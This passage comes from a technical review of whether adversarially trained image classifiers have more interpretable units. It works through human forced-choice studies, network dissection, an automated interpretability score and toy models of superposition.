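All these calculations concern the units of one robust network. Testing every unit would remove the sampling error but wouldn't show how a network trained with a different attack limit, or from different random starting weights, would score. Robust networks can differ a lot on other tests, as two architectures did in the surveys by Nanda and colleagues.

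### Finding the answer by elimination

A larger study wouldn't help if people can choose the right query image without understanding the unit. Every trial also shows the images that activate the unit least, and a participant can use them to rule out one of the two query images. In the original lab experiment by Borowski and colleagues, three participants stressed that the least-activating images were important to their decisions. When the researchers looked through the units themselves, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and they couldn't explain how.

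Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how often people succeed without useful examples of what activates the unit. In one of their examples, the least activating images make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, while the most activating images have no easily described theme. If one of the query images shows corn, a participant can pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to.

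Their control experiment used two networks from the nine-model study, the standard ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. Such images show little or nothing about what the unit detects, so people should have scored about 50%. On the ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials, with a 95% interval of 58.1% to 62.0%. On the transformer, 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials, with an interval of 51.3% to 55.9%.

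Elimination is the most likely explanation for the extra ten points on the ResNet-50. The query images probably didn't reveal the answer on their own, because Borowski and colleagues' participants scored close to chance on GoogLeNet when they saw no references. But in Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion experiment, people scored 60% without references because the covered photographs contained clues.

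The transformer's result is less secure. The intervals are calculated as if all answers were independent, but each person gave about 40 of them, and many answers must have been about the same units. Correct intervals would probably be wider, so the transformer's might include 50%.

A participant can learn something true about a unit from its least activating images by noticing that they share something that lowers the response. Using these images therefore isn't always a way around the task. But the participant still may not know what activates the unit, which is what most people mean by understanding it.

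Participants can also take a shortcut by sorting the photographs by subject. If a unit responds to fish scales, its most activating images will show fish, and its least activating images might show dogs. A participant can then match a fish with the other fish without noticing the scales. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues tried to block this by choosing least activating images from the same categories as the most activating ones. They searched each unit's 400 least activating images, and if the exact category was missing, they broadened it up to four times. Participants scored 76.2% on the standard ResNet-50's units with this control and 78.8% without it.

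The drop is small, and the two 95% intervals overlap slightly. But after looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues judged that the control had only partly worked, so the shortcut may account for more than 2.6 points. The shortcut could hide the kind of gain that supporters of robust networks expect. Suppose a standard unit responds to fish through a pattern people can't see, and a robust unit responds to the scales. The top photographs for both would show fish, so participants could score equally well on both by matching fish with fish.

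### Comparing networks with different baselines

Equal scores don't imply equal understanding if people can reach 60% on one network and 54% on another without useful examples. Colin and colleagues illustrate this with the two networks in their control experiment. In the nine-model study, people scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. After Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's baseline, the ranking reversed, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 23 points above.

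Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, though. A network with a baseline of 60% has only 40 points left to gain, while one with a baseline of 53.6% has 46.4. Suppose people can solve some trials by elimination, understand the unit in a share $u$ of the rest, and guess when neither works. If $b$ is the baseline and $S$ the full score, then

$$S = b + (1-b)\,u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{S-b}{1-b}.$$

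By this measure the two networks are almost equal.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with strongly activating references | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the points left to gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The formula assumes that people are no more likely to understand a unit on trials that they could also solve by elimination, and nobody has checked this. But applying it shows that the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. The original ranking was uncertain anyway, since a three-point gap is within the margin of error estimated above.

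The comparison also combines scores from one study with baselines from another, and scores can shift by several points between studies. Colin and colleagues repeated the standard test in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* and got 78.8%. They used nearly the same ResNet-50 units but different photographs and a different pool of participants. With that score, the ResNet-50's share would be 47% instead of 57.5%, a change far larger than the difference between the two networks in the table.

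For the dispute about robust units, the missing number is the baseline for the robust ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues ran the control only on the standard ResNet-50 and the transformer, and Zimmermann and colleagues report no such baseline for any of their nine networks. If both ResNet-50s score 80% and the standard one's baseline is 60%, people understand the standard network's units in 50% of the trials that elimination can't solve. The corresponding share for the robust network would be

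- 60% if its baseline were 50%
- 56% if its baseline were 55%
- 43% if its baseline were 65%.

Because the baseline is unknown, the test could have missed a gain, but under these assumptions not a large one. Even if elimination didn't help at all on the robust network, that network's share would be only ten points higher than the standard network's.

The unchanged score could equally conceal a loss. Participants should find elimination easier when the least activating images have an obvious theme. If adversarial training makes units respond to visible features at both ends of their range, it might raise the baseline, and an unchanged score would then mean that people learned less from the strongly activating images. Running the control on the robust network would show whether there was a gain or a loss, and it should not take many participants, since about 60 were enough for the standard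 network.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two replacement tests in which participants have no wrong photograph to rule out. Like the clicking test described earlier, both use features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons and show participants a synthesised image, strongly activating photographs and heatmaps.

The first test measures localizability, meaning whether people can predict where a feature will respond. The participant clicks on a spot in a new photograph, and the researchers compare the spot with a heatmap for that photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. The score is

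$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose 80% of a heatmap's pixels are below the mean because the feature responds mainly to one small area. A click on a pixel that has a higher value than 90% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one that has a higher value than 40% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel exactly at the mean scores 0.5 on any heatmap.

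Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level for every feature, but this isn't quite what random clicks would average. In the example, 80% of random clicks would land below the mean and score 0.25 on average, and the other 20% would average 0.75, giving 0.35 overall. Colin and colleagues stated in the first version of the paper that random clicks average 0.5, but removed the statement when they revised it. The new test's baseline therefore also varies, but here random clicks score lower on features with concentrated responses.

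The other test measures whether people can put the feature into words, which Colin and colleagues call semanticity. Participants write a short description and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers use CLIP to measure how plausible a description is, meaning how well it fits the image patches where the feature responds most. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description of an unrelated feature would get about 0.19. The researchers also use a language model to measure agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

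The study analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives each network's median localizability, plausibility and agreement, and its average confidence rating.

| Network | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
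| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, trained on labelled images, beat the four newer networks of about the same size on all three measures of understanding. The tests can therefore detect differences between networks, with gaps of up to 15 points in localizability. Accuracy didn't explain the differences, since none of the three measures was significantly correlated with how well the networks classified ImageNet photographs or divided images into labelled regions.

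The size of the gaps depends partly on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B still ranked first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The smaller ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The descriptions don't depend on a heatmap for a new photograph, and their plausibility scores were more stable. When the researchers rescored the descriptions with six other vision-language models, ViT-B came first and SigLIP last each time among the five networks of similar size.

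They also looked for properties that predict how well people understand a network's features. The best predictor was locality, which is how concentrated a feature's response is in a small part of the image. It correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Some link with the clicking test is unsurprising, because a concentrated response gives people a definite place to look, but locality also predicted how well people described features. Matching people's broad judgments of similarity, discussed earlier, was another predictor, but attending to the same parts of an image as people was not.

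These correlations come from only six networks, too few to separate locality from the other differences between them. They also differ from the result of the nine-model study, in which the local contrast of a unit's activation map didn't reliably predict the unit's score. Both results can be right, because the first compares the averages of different transformers and the second compares units within a convolutional network.

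Colin and colleagues do not describe any of their six networks as adversarially trained, and they list robustness among the factors they haven't examined, so their results can't show whether a robust network would do better on these tests. The locality result would suggest that it would if adversarial training made responses more concentrated. Lunk and colleagues found sparser gradients, but these don't establish that responses are more concentrated, because gradients show which pixels affect the network's output, and those may not be the pixels where a feature responds.

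The design would also make a small gain easier to detect. In a pilot with 80 neurons, Colin and colleagues found that testing more neurons improved the estimate of a network's average faster than collecting more answers on each one. They then tested between 545 and 1,305 features per network. The nine-model study collected 2,520 answers per network on 84 units. Spreading those answers over 840 units, with three answers each, would have reduced the standard error of a difference from 2.3 points to about 1.2, assuming an average score of 80% and the pilot's standard deviation. The scores for individual units would have been much less reliable.

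### Confidence without accuracy

In the description test, people were most confident about DINOv2, although it ranked last in localizability and agreement and second to last in plausibility. Other researchers had treated its features as a reference for interpretable representations. Across the six networks, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30), and six networks are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero.

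People were sometimes sure of interpretations that fitted a feature poorly, and sometimes doubted descriptions that were accurate. Feeling that you understand a feature is therefore an unreliable guide to both that feature and the network it comes from.

In the nine-model study, participants' confidence in answers based on synthesised images had little to do with whether the answers were right. This matters for robust networks because much of the appeal of their clear synthesised images is that viewers feel they can tell what a unit detects. Participants also gave higher confidence ratings with photographs than with synthesised images for every network tested with both, including the robust ResNet-50.

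## What automated measures say, and whether robust units are merely simpler

Human tests are so expensive that the main comparison covered only 84 units of one robust ResNet-50, but automated measures can cover every unit in a network. Network dissection checks whether a unit's responses coincide with things that people have outlined in images, and its results for robust networks are mixed. The machine interpretability score estimates how people would do on the forced-choice test, and it ranks the robust ResNet-50 below the standard one.

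### Labelling a unit by overlap

Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs a set of images in which people have marked where each of many concepts appears. There are about 1,400 concepts of six types: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The procedure for each unit is:

1. Run every image through the network and enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image.
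2. Keep only the pixels where the response exceeds a high threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both above the threshold and inside the concept's outline, and divide by the pixels that are either.
4. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest result.

If $M(x)$ is the set of pixels above the threshold in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the set that people marked as concept $c$, the overlap is

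$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

"IoU" stands for intersection over union. Suppose there are only two images, a zebra on grass and a tiled floor. In the zebra image, the unit is active on 3,000 pixels, the "striped" outline covers 5,000, and they share 2,000, so the union is 6,000. On the floor, the unit is active on 1,000 pixels and nothing is striped, which raises the union to 7,000. The IoU with "striped" is 2,000/7,000, or 0.29. If the grass covers 20,000 pixels and shares 500 with the unit's active area, the IoU with "grass" is 500/23,500, or 0.02. The unit is a "striped" detector because its IoU with "striped" is higher.

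Real overlaps can be much smaller than 0.29. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) describe an AlexNet unit labelled "spiralled" with an overlap of 0.057. The photographs that activate it most strongly include car wheels and clocks. The label is a reasonable hint, but someone who knew nothing else about the unit would often be wrong about when it responds.

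### More colours and textures, fewer objects

Chen and colleagues ran network dissection on standard and robust versions of AlexNet (1,152 channels), GoogLeNet (5,808) and ResNet-50 (3,904). They trained the robust versions with the same attack settings as Engstrom and colleagues.

The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. In AlexNet, colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. ResNet-50 showed the same trend. The percentage increases for colour are large partly because the standard networks had few colour detectors. The standard ResNet-50 had 127, about 3% of the channels tested. In each network, 10% to 15% of the channels moved to the simpler types.

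The remaining object detectors also shifted toward simpler objects. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer channels for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings.

Other kinds of training can also produce this result. Chen and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained on pictures whose original textures had been replaced by those of paintings. It too had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors than the standard network. After further training on ordinary photographs, it had more object detectors and fewer texture detectors than before.

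Robust units also responded to fewer concepts on average. Robust AlexNet units averaged 22.43 concepts and standard ones 26.07, counting every concept with an overlap of at least 0.01. ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. This is the most direct evidence from network dissection that robust units are less mixed, but the difference is only 14% and the threshold is very loose. A unit that responds only to stripes could count as detecting "striped", "banded" and "zebra". A unit that matched no concept on the list would have a count of zero, and so appear perfectly specialised.

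The photographs that Chen and colleagues show are more persuasive. They took the channel that best matched "striped" in each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers and displayed its top 49 images. The robust network's images showed edges, bars, grids and zebras, while the standard network's also included curly patterns and dogs' faces. But five channels per network, all chosen for one label, are too few to show that robust units are generally this much more uniform. If they were, people should have scored higher on them in the forced-choice test with photographs.

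### What a label leaves out

Robust networks have more texture detectors than standard ones, but they rely less on texture when they classify images. Chen and colleagues tested this with images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the networks named one of the two objects, the robust ones named the one that matched the outline about 67% of the time, and the standard ones about 25%.

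To measure how the units contributed, they set one channel at a time to zero and counted how many of these decisions changed. In the standard AlexNet, units labelled as texture detectors mattered almost twice as much for texture-based decisions as for shape-based ones. In the robust AlexNet, they mattered about equally for both. It is therefore harder to infer a unit's role from its texture label in the robust network than in the standard one. A person might easily recognise what a unit detects and still not know what the network uses it for.

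Chen and colleagues conclude that a single label doesn't fully describe a unit. They also suggest adding simple patterns such as single lines and silhouettes to the list of concepts. If robust units often respond to such patterns, network dissection currently gives them the nearest available label, which may be a texture.

### Which units keep their concept under attack

So far, all the images have been unaltered. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) asked whether a unit that seems to detect an object still does so on adversarial images. They made 500,000 such images that fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and an 18-layer ResNet, then identified the images that activated each unit most.

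One neuron in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. In adversarial images, it responded to other objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, and didn't respond to actual birds. Neurons for objects and parts generally failed this way more often than neurons for simpler features. Dong and colleagues argue that these neurons had always responded to patches that helped the network pick a class, rather than to objects themselves, and that the patches happened to coincide with the objects in ordinary photographs.

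They then trained the networks on a mixture of original and adversarial images. Besides the usual loss, they penalised any difference in the last convolutional layer's activity between the two versions of an image. After this training, neurons responded to much the same content in ordinary and adversarial images.

This supports the selectivity explanation, in which standard units respond partly to patterns people can't see. But the extra penalty directly trains units to respond the same way under attack, so it isn't clear how much ordinary adversarial training would achieve. The retrained networks also only had to resist adversarial images made to fool the original networks, which is easier than resisting a new attack.

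Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with network dissection in a shorter paper with the same title. The table shows the percentage of units with a label of any type, summed from the paper's figures for the six types, and the percentage labelled as object detectors. Each cell gives the standard network's figure first, then the retrained network's.

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
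|---|---|---|---|
| Any label, ordinary images | 38.7 → 42.2 | 62.4 → 64.6 | 57.5 → 69.8 |
| Object detectors, ordinary images | 17.2 → 16.4 | 34.6 → 30.9 | 33.8 → 33.8 |
| Any label, adversarial images | 28.6 → 35.2 | 13.0 → 40.3 | 12.2 → 26.7 |
| Object detectors, adversarial images | 10.2 → 11.3 | 6.4 → 17.4 | 6.1 → 6.8 |

Whether the training made the networks more interpretable depends on what is counted. The share of units with any label rose in all three networks, by up to 12 percentage points on ordinary images. Most of the extra labels are textures, which rose from 12.7% to 21.3% of units in ResNet-18. The share of object detectors did not rise in any of the networks on those images, and it fell slightly in two. Chen and colleagues counted concepts per unit and found a modest gain for robust networks.

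Each of these counts has limits. Counting only objects is too strict if the aim is to predict a unit's response, because a texture can be as easy to recognise as an object. But if all labelled units count, a network may score highly just because many of its units match easy concepts.

All three retrained networks kept more of their labels under attack, but in ResNet-18 about three quarters of the improvement was in textures. Its share of texture detectors on adversarial images rose from 4.3% to 15.0%, while its share of object detectors barely increased. Only VGG-16 kept many more of its object detectors.

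Dong and colleagues also measured whether the images that activate a neuron come from related classes. If $p_i$ is the share of a neuron's images that belong to class $i$, the score is

$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and $\sigma$ sets how fast relatedness falls with distance. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1. With $\sigma = 1$, a neuron split evenly between two closely related classes ($d = 2$) scores 0.57, and one split between a Persian cat and a wolfhound ($d = 4$) scores 0.50.

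On ordinary images, the average score for ResNet-18 went from 0.0261 to 0.0251 after retraining, and the other two networks also changed little. On adversarial images, ResNet-18's average rose from 0.0133 to 0.0206. The small change on ordinary images resembles the human results, in which adversarial training made little difference with photographs. However, simple features score low on this measure even when people would understand them at once. A neuron that responds to anything yellow, for example, will score low because yellow things belong to many classes.

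### An automated forced-choice test

The machine interpretability score (MIS) uses no list of concepts. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the forced-choice test but replaced the human participant with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and was tuned on human judgments.

Call a trial's strongly and weakly activating reference images $E^+$ and $E^-$, and its two query images $q^+$ and $q^-$. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The measure first computes how much closer each query is to the strongly activating set:

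$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-).$$

It then turns the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly, and averages over $N = 20$ trials:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-))}}, \qquad \text{MIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly a given difference affects the measure's probability. The paper reports a value of 0.16, but DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying the difference by 0.16 could never give a probability above 0.66. Presumably the difference is divided by 0.16 instead, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 6.25.

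Suppose a unit responds to stripes and the queries are a striped shirt and a plain wall. The shirt has an average similarity of 0.45 to the strongly activating images and 0.20 to the weakly activating ones, so $\Delta(q^+)$ is 0.25. The wall has average similarities of 0.20 and 0.35, so $\Delta(q^-)$ is −0.15. These two $\Delta$ values differ by 0.40, which gives a probability of 0.92.

The example also shows that elimination can raise the MIS, as it can raise human scores. If the shirt were equally similar to both sets, the wall's resemblance to the weakly activating images would still give a probability of 0.72. A high MIS, like a high human score, therefore doesn't guarantee that the strongly activating images were informative.

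Zimmermann and colleagues checked the MIS against the human scores from their earlier study, having used only 5% of the units to set $\alpha$. The correlation was 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units, where noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. They also tested new participants on the units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with the highest and lowest MIS. As predicted, participants found the high-scoring units easy and the low-scoring ones hard.

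The 0.98 correlation gives limited support for using the MIS to compare a robust network with a standard one. Two networks in the human study were also tested on harder versions of the task, which brought the total to 14 conditions and widened the range of scores. A measure could correlate highly with human scores by tracking the difficulty of each version, even if it couldn't reliably rank networks that all score about 80%. The correlation across units is stronger evidence that the MIS tracks what people can see.

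### Where the robust ResNet-50 ranks

Computing the MIS for a typical network takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that paying people to do the same evaluation would have cost over a billion dollars. With photographs as references, the networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest.

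The paper doesn't give the robust ResNet-50's score, but its chart orders the networks by average score and marks the nine from the human study. Among those nine, the standard ResNet-50 appears third and the robust one fifth. The gap is probably small, because the whole range is only 11 points and most of the variation is at the two ends of the ranking.

The chart makes it less likely that the human study missed a large gain by testing too few units. The MIS covers every unit outside the first and last layers, except those that never change, so chance in choosing units can't explain the ranking. It includes all 2,048 units of the penultimate layer, which provides most of the evidence for robust units. Those units could still be clearer in the robust network if its other units were less clear.

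Adversarial training doesn't seem to have helped the hardest units either. An improvement in only those units would barely move the average, yet differences between networks come mostly from the hard units, since the easiest score around 0.95 in every network. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also ranked the networks by their 5th percentile, the score that 95% of a network's units exceed. The robust ResNet-50 again ranks below the standard one.

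However, averaging over more units doesn't remove DreamSim's consistent errors. If it underrates the kind of similarity that robust units respond to, such as a shared texture in otherwise different scenes, the robust network's score will be too low no matter how many units it includes. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that robust units are less interpretable, but the ranking doesn't support the claim that they are more interpretable.

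The measure also works with synthesised images, where its correlation with human scores across networks was 0.95. Any explanation of adversarial training's effect has to account for why it improved people's scores with synthesised images but not with photographs.

### Simpler features as an explanation

Robust units may seem more interpretable because they respond to simpler things. Gradient ascent can easily fill an image with stripes or blue, and a viewer can easily recognise them. A dog's face is harder, because the eyes and nose have to be in roughly the right places. If adversarial training replaces some dog detectors with texture detectors, the synthesised images will look clearer on average even if neither kind of detector has become easier to visualise. This explanation requires only that the robust network have more units of an easy kind, whereas the selectivity and search explanations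 both assume that a typical robust unit responds differently from a standard one.

Zimmermann and colleagues found some support for the general idea when they tracked the MIS of a standard ResNet-50 over 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because its units depended heavily on colour. The average MIS rose to about 0.93 after one epoch, with the largest increases in the later layers, then fell for the rest of training while accuracy improved.

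Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesize that a network first learns simple detectors that people easily understand. It might learn one for blue, for example, because blue makes a fish slightly more likely. Later, they suggest, the network replaces these with more complex detectors that classify better but are harder to interpret. They looked at units whose scores had dropped sharply, and the photographs that activated these units seemed to show less obvious features at the end of training than after the first epoch.

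The more accurate of the 835 networks also tended to have less interpretable units. An earlier preprint of the work, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, shows a correlation of −0.54 between accuracy and average MIS. Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 reached 57.90% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.13% for the standard one. If lower accuracy generally means simpler and clearer units, the robust network should have clearer units simply because it is less accurate.

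With synthesised images, the human scores fit this prediction, since the two models with the highest scores were both less accurate than the standard ResNet-50. The prediction fails with photographs. The robust network is 18 points less accurate than the standard one, yet people didn't score clearly higher on it and its MIS ranks lower. A standard ResNet-50 stopped early in training, at about the robust network's accuracy, would probably have a higher MIS. So either the robust network's simpler units don't make it easier to interpret from photographs, or something else about adversarial training cancels the benefit.

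Simplicity can't fully explain interpretability within a network either. If it did, the early layers would have the clearest units, because they detect the simplest features. The MIS starts high in the first layers, but it falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily after that, and drops again only in the last tenth. Units in the later layers, which can respond to complex patterns, are often easier to predict than units in the early ones.

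The link between accuracy and interpretability also depends on the networks and the measure. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between task performance and how well people understood features in the six vision transformers they tested. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found a pattern closer to the opposite of the MIS trend. On their measures, smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually had less interpretable units, as did vision transformers.

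SemanticLens takes the images that activate a unit most and crops them to the part responsible for the response. It passes the crops through a model such as CLIP, which turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The average of these lists, typically taken across 30 crops, summarizes the unit, and researchers can compare it with other units or with words. Dreyer and colleagues use these numbers to compute how coherent a unit's examples are ("clarity"), whether they fall into several unrelated concepts ("polysemanticity") and whether different units encode the same thing ("redundancy").

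The choice of similarity model could explain part of the conflict. CLIP learned from captions, which mention dogs more often than patches of brown fur, so it may rate nine dogs as more similar than nine objects with the same texture. That would favour networks with many object detectors, which tend to be more accurate. DreamSim's developers tuned it on how similar images look, so it may give higher scores for a shared colour or texture. SemanticLens also uses no weakly activating images, so what fails to activate a unit can't raise that unit's score.

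If this is right, a robust network could score worse on SemanticLens than a standard one for the same reason that it gains texture labels in network dissection. Neither result would show that people find its units harder or easier to understand.

To separate simplicity from other effects, researchers could compare networks that differ in adversarial training but not in accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested two suitable ResNet-50s, trained with AdvProp, a method that mixes original and adversarial images. These networks reached 77.31% and 77.01% accuracy on ordinary photographs, slightly more than the standard network. They still relied on texture more than shape, so they fall between the standard network and the fully robust one. But if the images synthesised for their units were clearer than those for a standard network's units, lost accuracy couldn't be the reason.

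### Whether simpler units count as more interpretable

Even if a network's units became clearer only because they detected simpler features, each unit would still be easier to predict, which is a real gain in interpretability by the forced-choice test's definition. Simpler units can also be useful for some purposes. For example, Singla and Feizi wanted to know whether a classifier relied on the water behind a duck, and a unit that responds to the texture of water would be enough to suggest that it did.

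Simpler units are less useful to someone who wants to know how the network recognises a duck. If no unit detects ducks or their parts, the network has to recognise them by combining many units for colours, edges and textures, and that combination still has to be explained. Chen and colleagues argue that a robust network needs more units to do the same task because each unit computes something more limited. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that the robust network lost much more accuracy than the standard one when each ImageNet class could use only ten units. Simpler units may therefore be easier to understand individually but make the connections between them harder to understand.

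After one epoch of training, the ResNet-50's average MIS was about 0.93, higher than that of any of the 835 fully trained networks. But at that stage the network is still bad at recognising objects, so it is of little use for understanding how networks recognise them. Comparing unit scores is most informative when the networks are about equally good at the task, and the robust and standard ResNet-50s are not.

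This matters for attempts to train networks to be interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues hope to develop a version of the MIS that networks can be trained to optimize directly, but they warn that the resulting networks could score well while their decisions remain hard to understand. For example, most units might become simple colour detectors, which would raise the score, while a few uninterpretable units handled the hard part of recognition.

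## Whether the single neuron is the right thing to test

The forced-choice test, network dissection and the machine interpretability score all examine one unit at a time. If a network's features don't correspond to individual units, these tests could miss a benefit of adversarial training. A third position in the dispute is therefore that robust networks may have cleaner features than standard ones, even though people find their neurons no easier to predict.

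The position depends on the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature gets a direction, which is a pattern of activity across several units, instead of its own unit. There isn't room for all these directions to be at right angles, so features interfere with one another. This interference usually does little harm because any one image contains only a few of the features.

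### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent stripes, feathers and wheels. It could use these directions:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 0 |
| Feathers | 0 | 1 |
| Wheels | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The layer's activity is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the image. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction. If the strengths are $s$, $f$ and $w$, it gets

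$$\text{stripes} = s + 0.71\,w, \qquad \text{feathers} = f - 0.71\,w.$$

The terms in $w$ are interference. They vanish when the image contains no wheels.

Now suppose the network answers "stripes" or "feathers", whichever reading is larger, and an image has feathers at 0.6, stripes at 0.4 and no wheels. An attacker can change the three strengths by an L2 distance of up to 0.12. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a linear network the best attack changes each feature in proportion to how well its direction aligns with the difference between the two answers' directions. Here the proportions are 1 for stripes, −1 for feathers and 1.41 for wheels, so the attacker raises stripes by 0.06, lowers feathers by 0.06 and adds 0.085 of wheels.

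The altered image still has more feathers than stripes, 0.54 against 0.46. But the network computes 0.48 for feathers and 0.52 for stripes, so it gives the wrong answer. Without interference, the same attacker could have narrowed the original gap of 0.2 by only 0.17, which isn't enough to change the answer.

The attack works by adding a small amount of a feature unrelated to either answer. In a layer with thousands of features, an attacker could add small amounts of many at once, which may be why adversarial changes look like noise.

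Superposition also makes units harder to understand. Unit 1 responds to both stripes and wheels, so the photographs that activate it most might show zebras and bicycles. If adversarial training made the network stop representing wheels, unit 1 would respond only to stripes.

### Toy networks

Much of the evidence linking superposition to robustness comes from toy networks, small ones trained on artificial data with known features. Stevinson and colleagues used networks with more classes than dimensions. PGD found attacks that closely matched those their theory predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random directions. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% with four classes to 11.1% with eight. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Stevinson and colleagues conclude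 that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the only cause.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, asked whether making a network robust also reduces its superposition. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

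Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of all the squared entries of $W$ roughly counts the represented features. Dividing by the number of hidden units gives the features per dimension:

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{20}.$$

A network that represents 50 features scores 2.5, and any score above 1 means superposition. (The published formula divides by $n$, which the paper also uses for the 100 features, but the measure only makes sense with the 20 hidden units.)

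Gorton and Lewis trained networks on data of varying sparsity, with and without adversarial examples. The attacks changed each input by 10% of its length. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one pair that they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. But robust networks were often harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

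Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for the mechanism in the same toy network. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features altogether, and those features tended to interfere more with the others. When the data had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. The standard network dropped no features at the two highest levels.

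Elimadi equates the weak features with "non-robust" ones, which help a network on ordinary inputs but don't survive small perturbations. The design of the data makes the loss of these features almost inevitable. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, while the attack, at 10% of the average input's length, has a size of roughly 1. The attack can therefore change any weak feature by several times its maximum value, so the network gains little by representing it. The experiment also doesn't show that people would recognise the surviving features. Elimadi leaves open whether less superposition makes real networks more interpretable.

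We can't predict from these toy results how single neurons will behave. The hidden layer applies no nonlinear step to its units, so replacing $W$ with a rotated version $QW$ leaves $W^\top W$, and therefore every output, unchanged. Adversarial training could halve the superposition and still leave each neuron responding to a mixture of features, like the rotated stripe and feather units described earlier. The third position is right only if something like this happens in real networks.

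### A theory that predicts purer neurons

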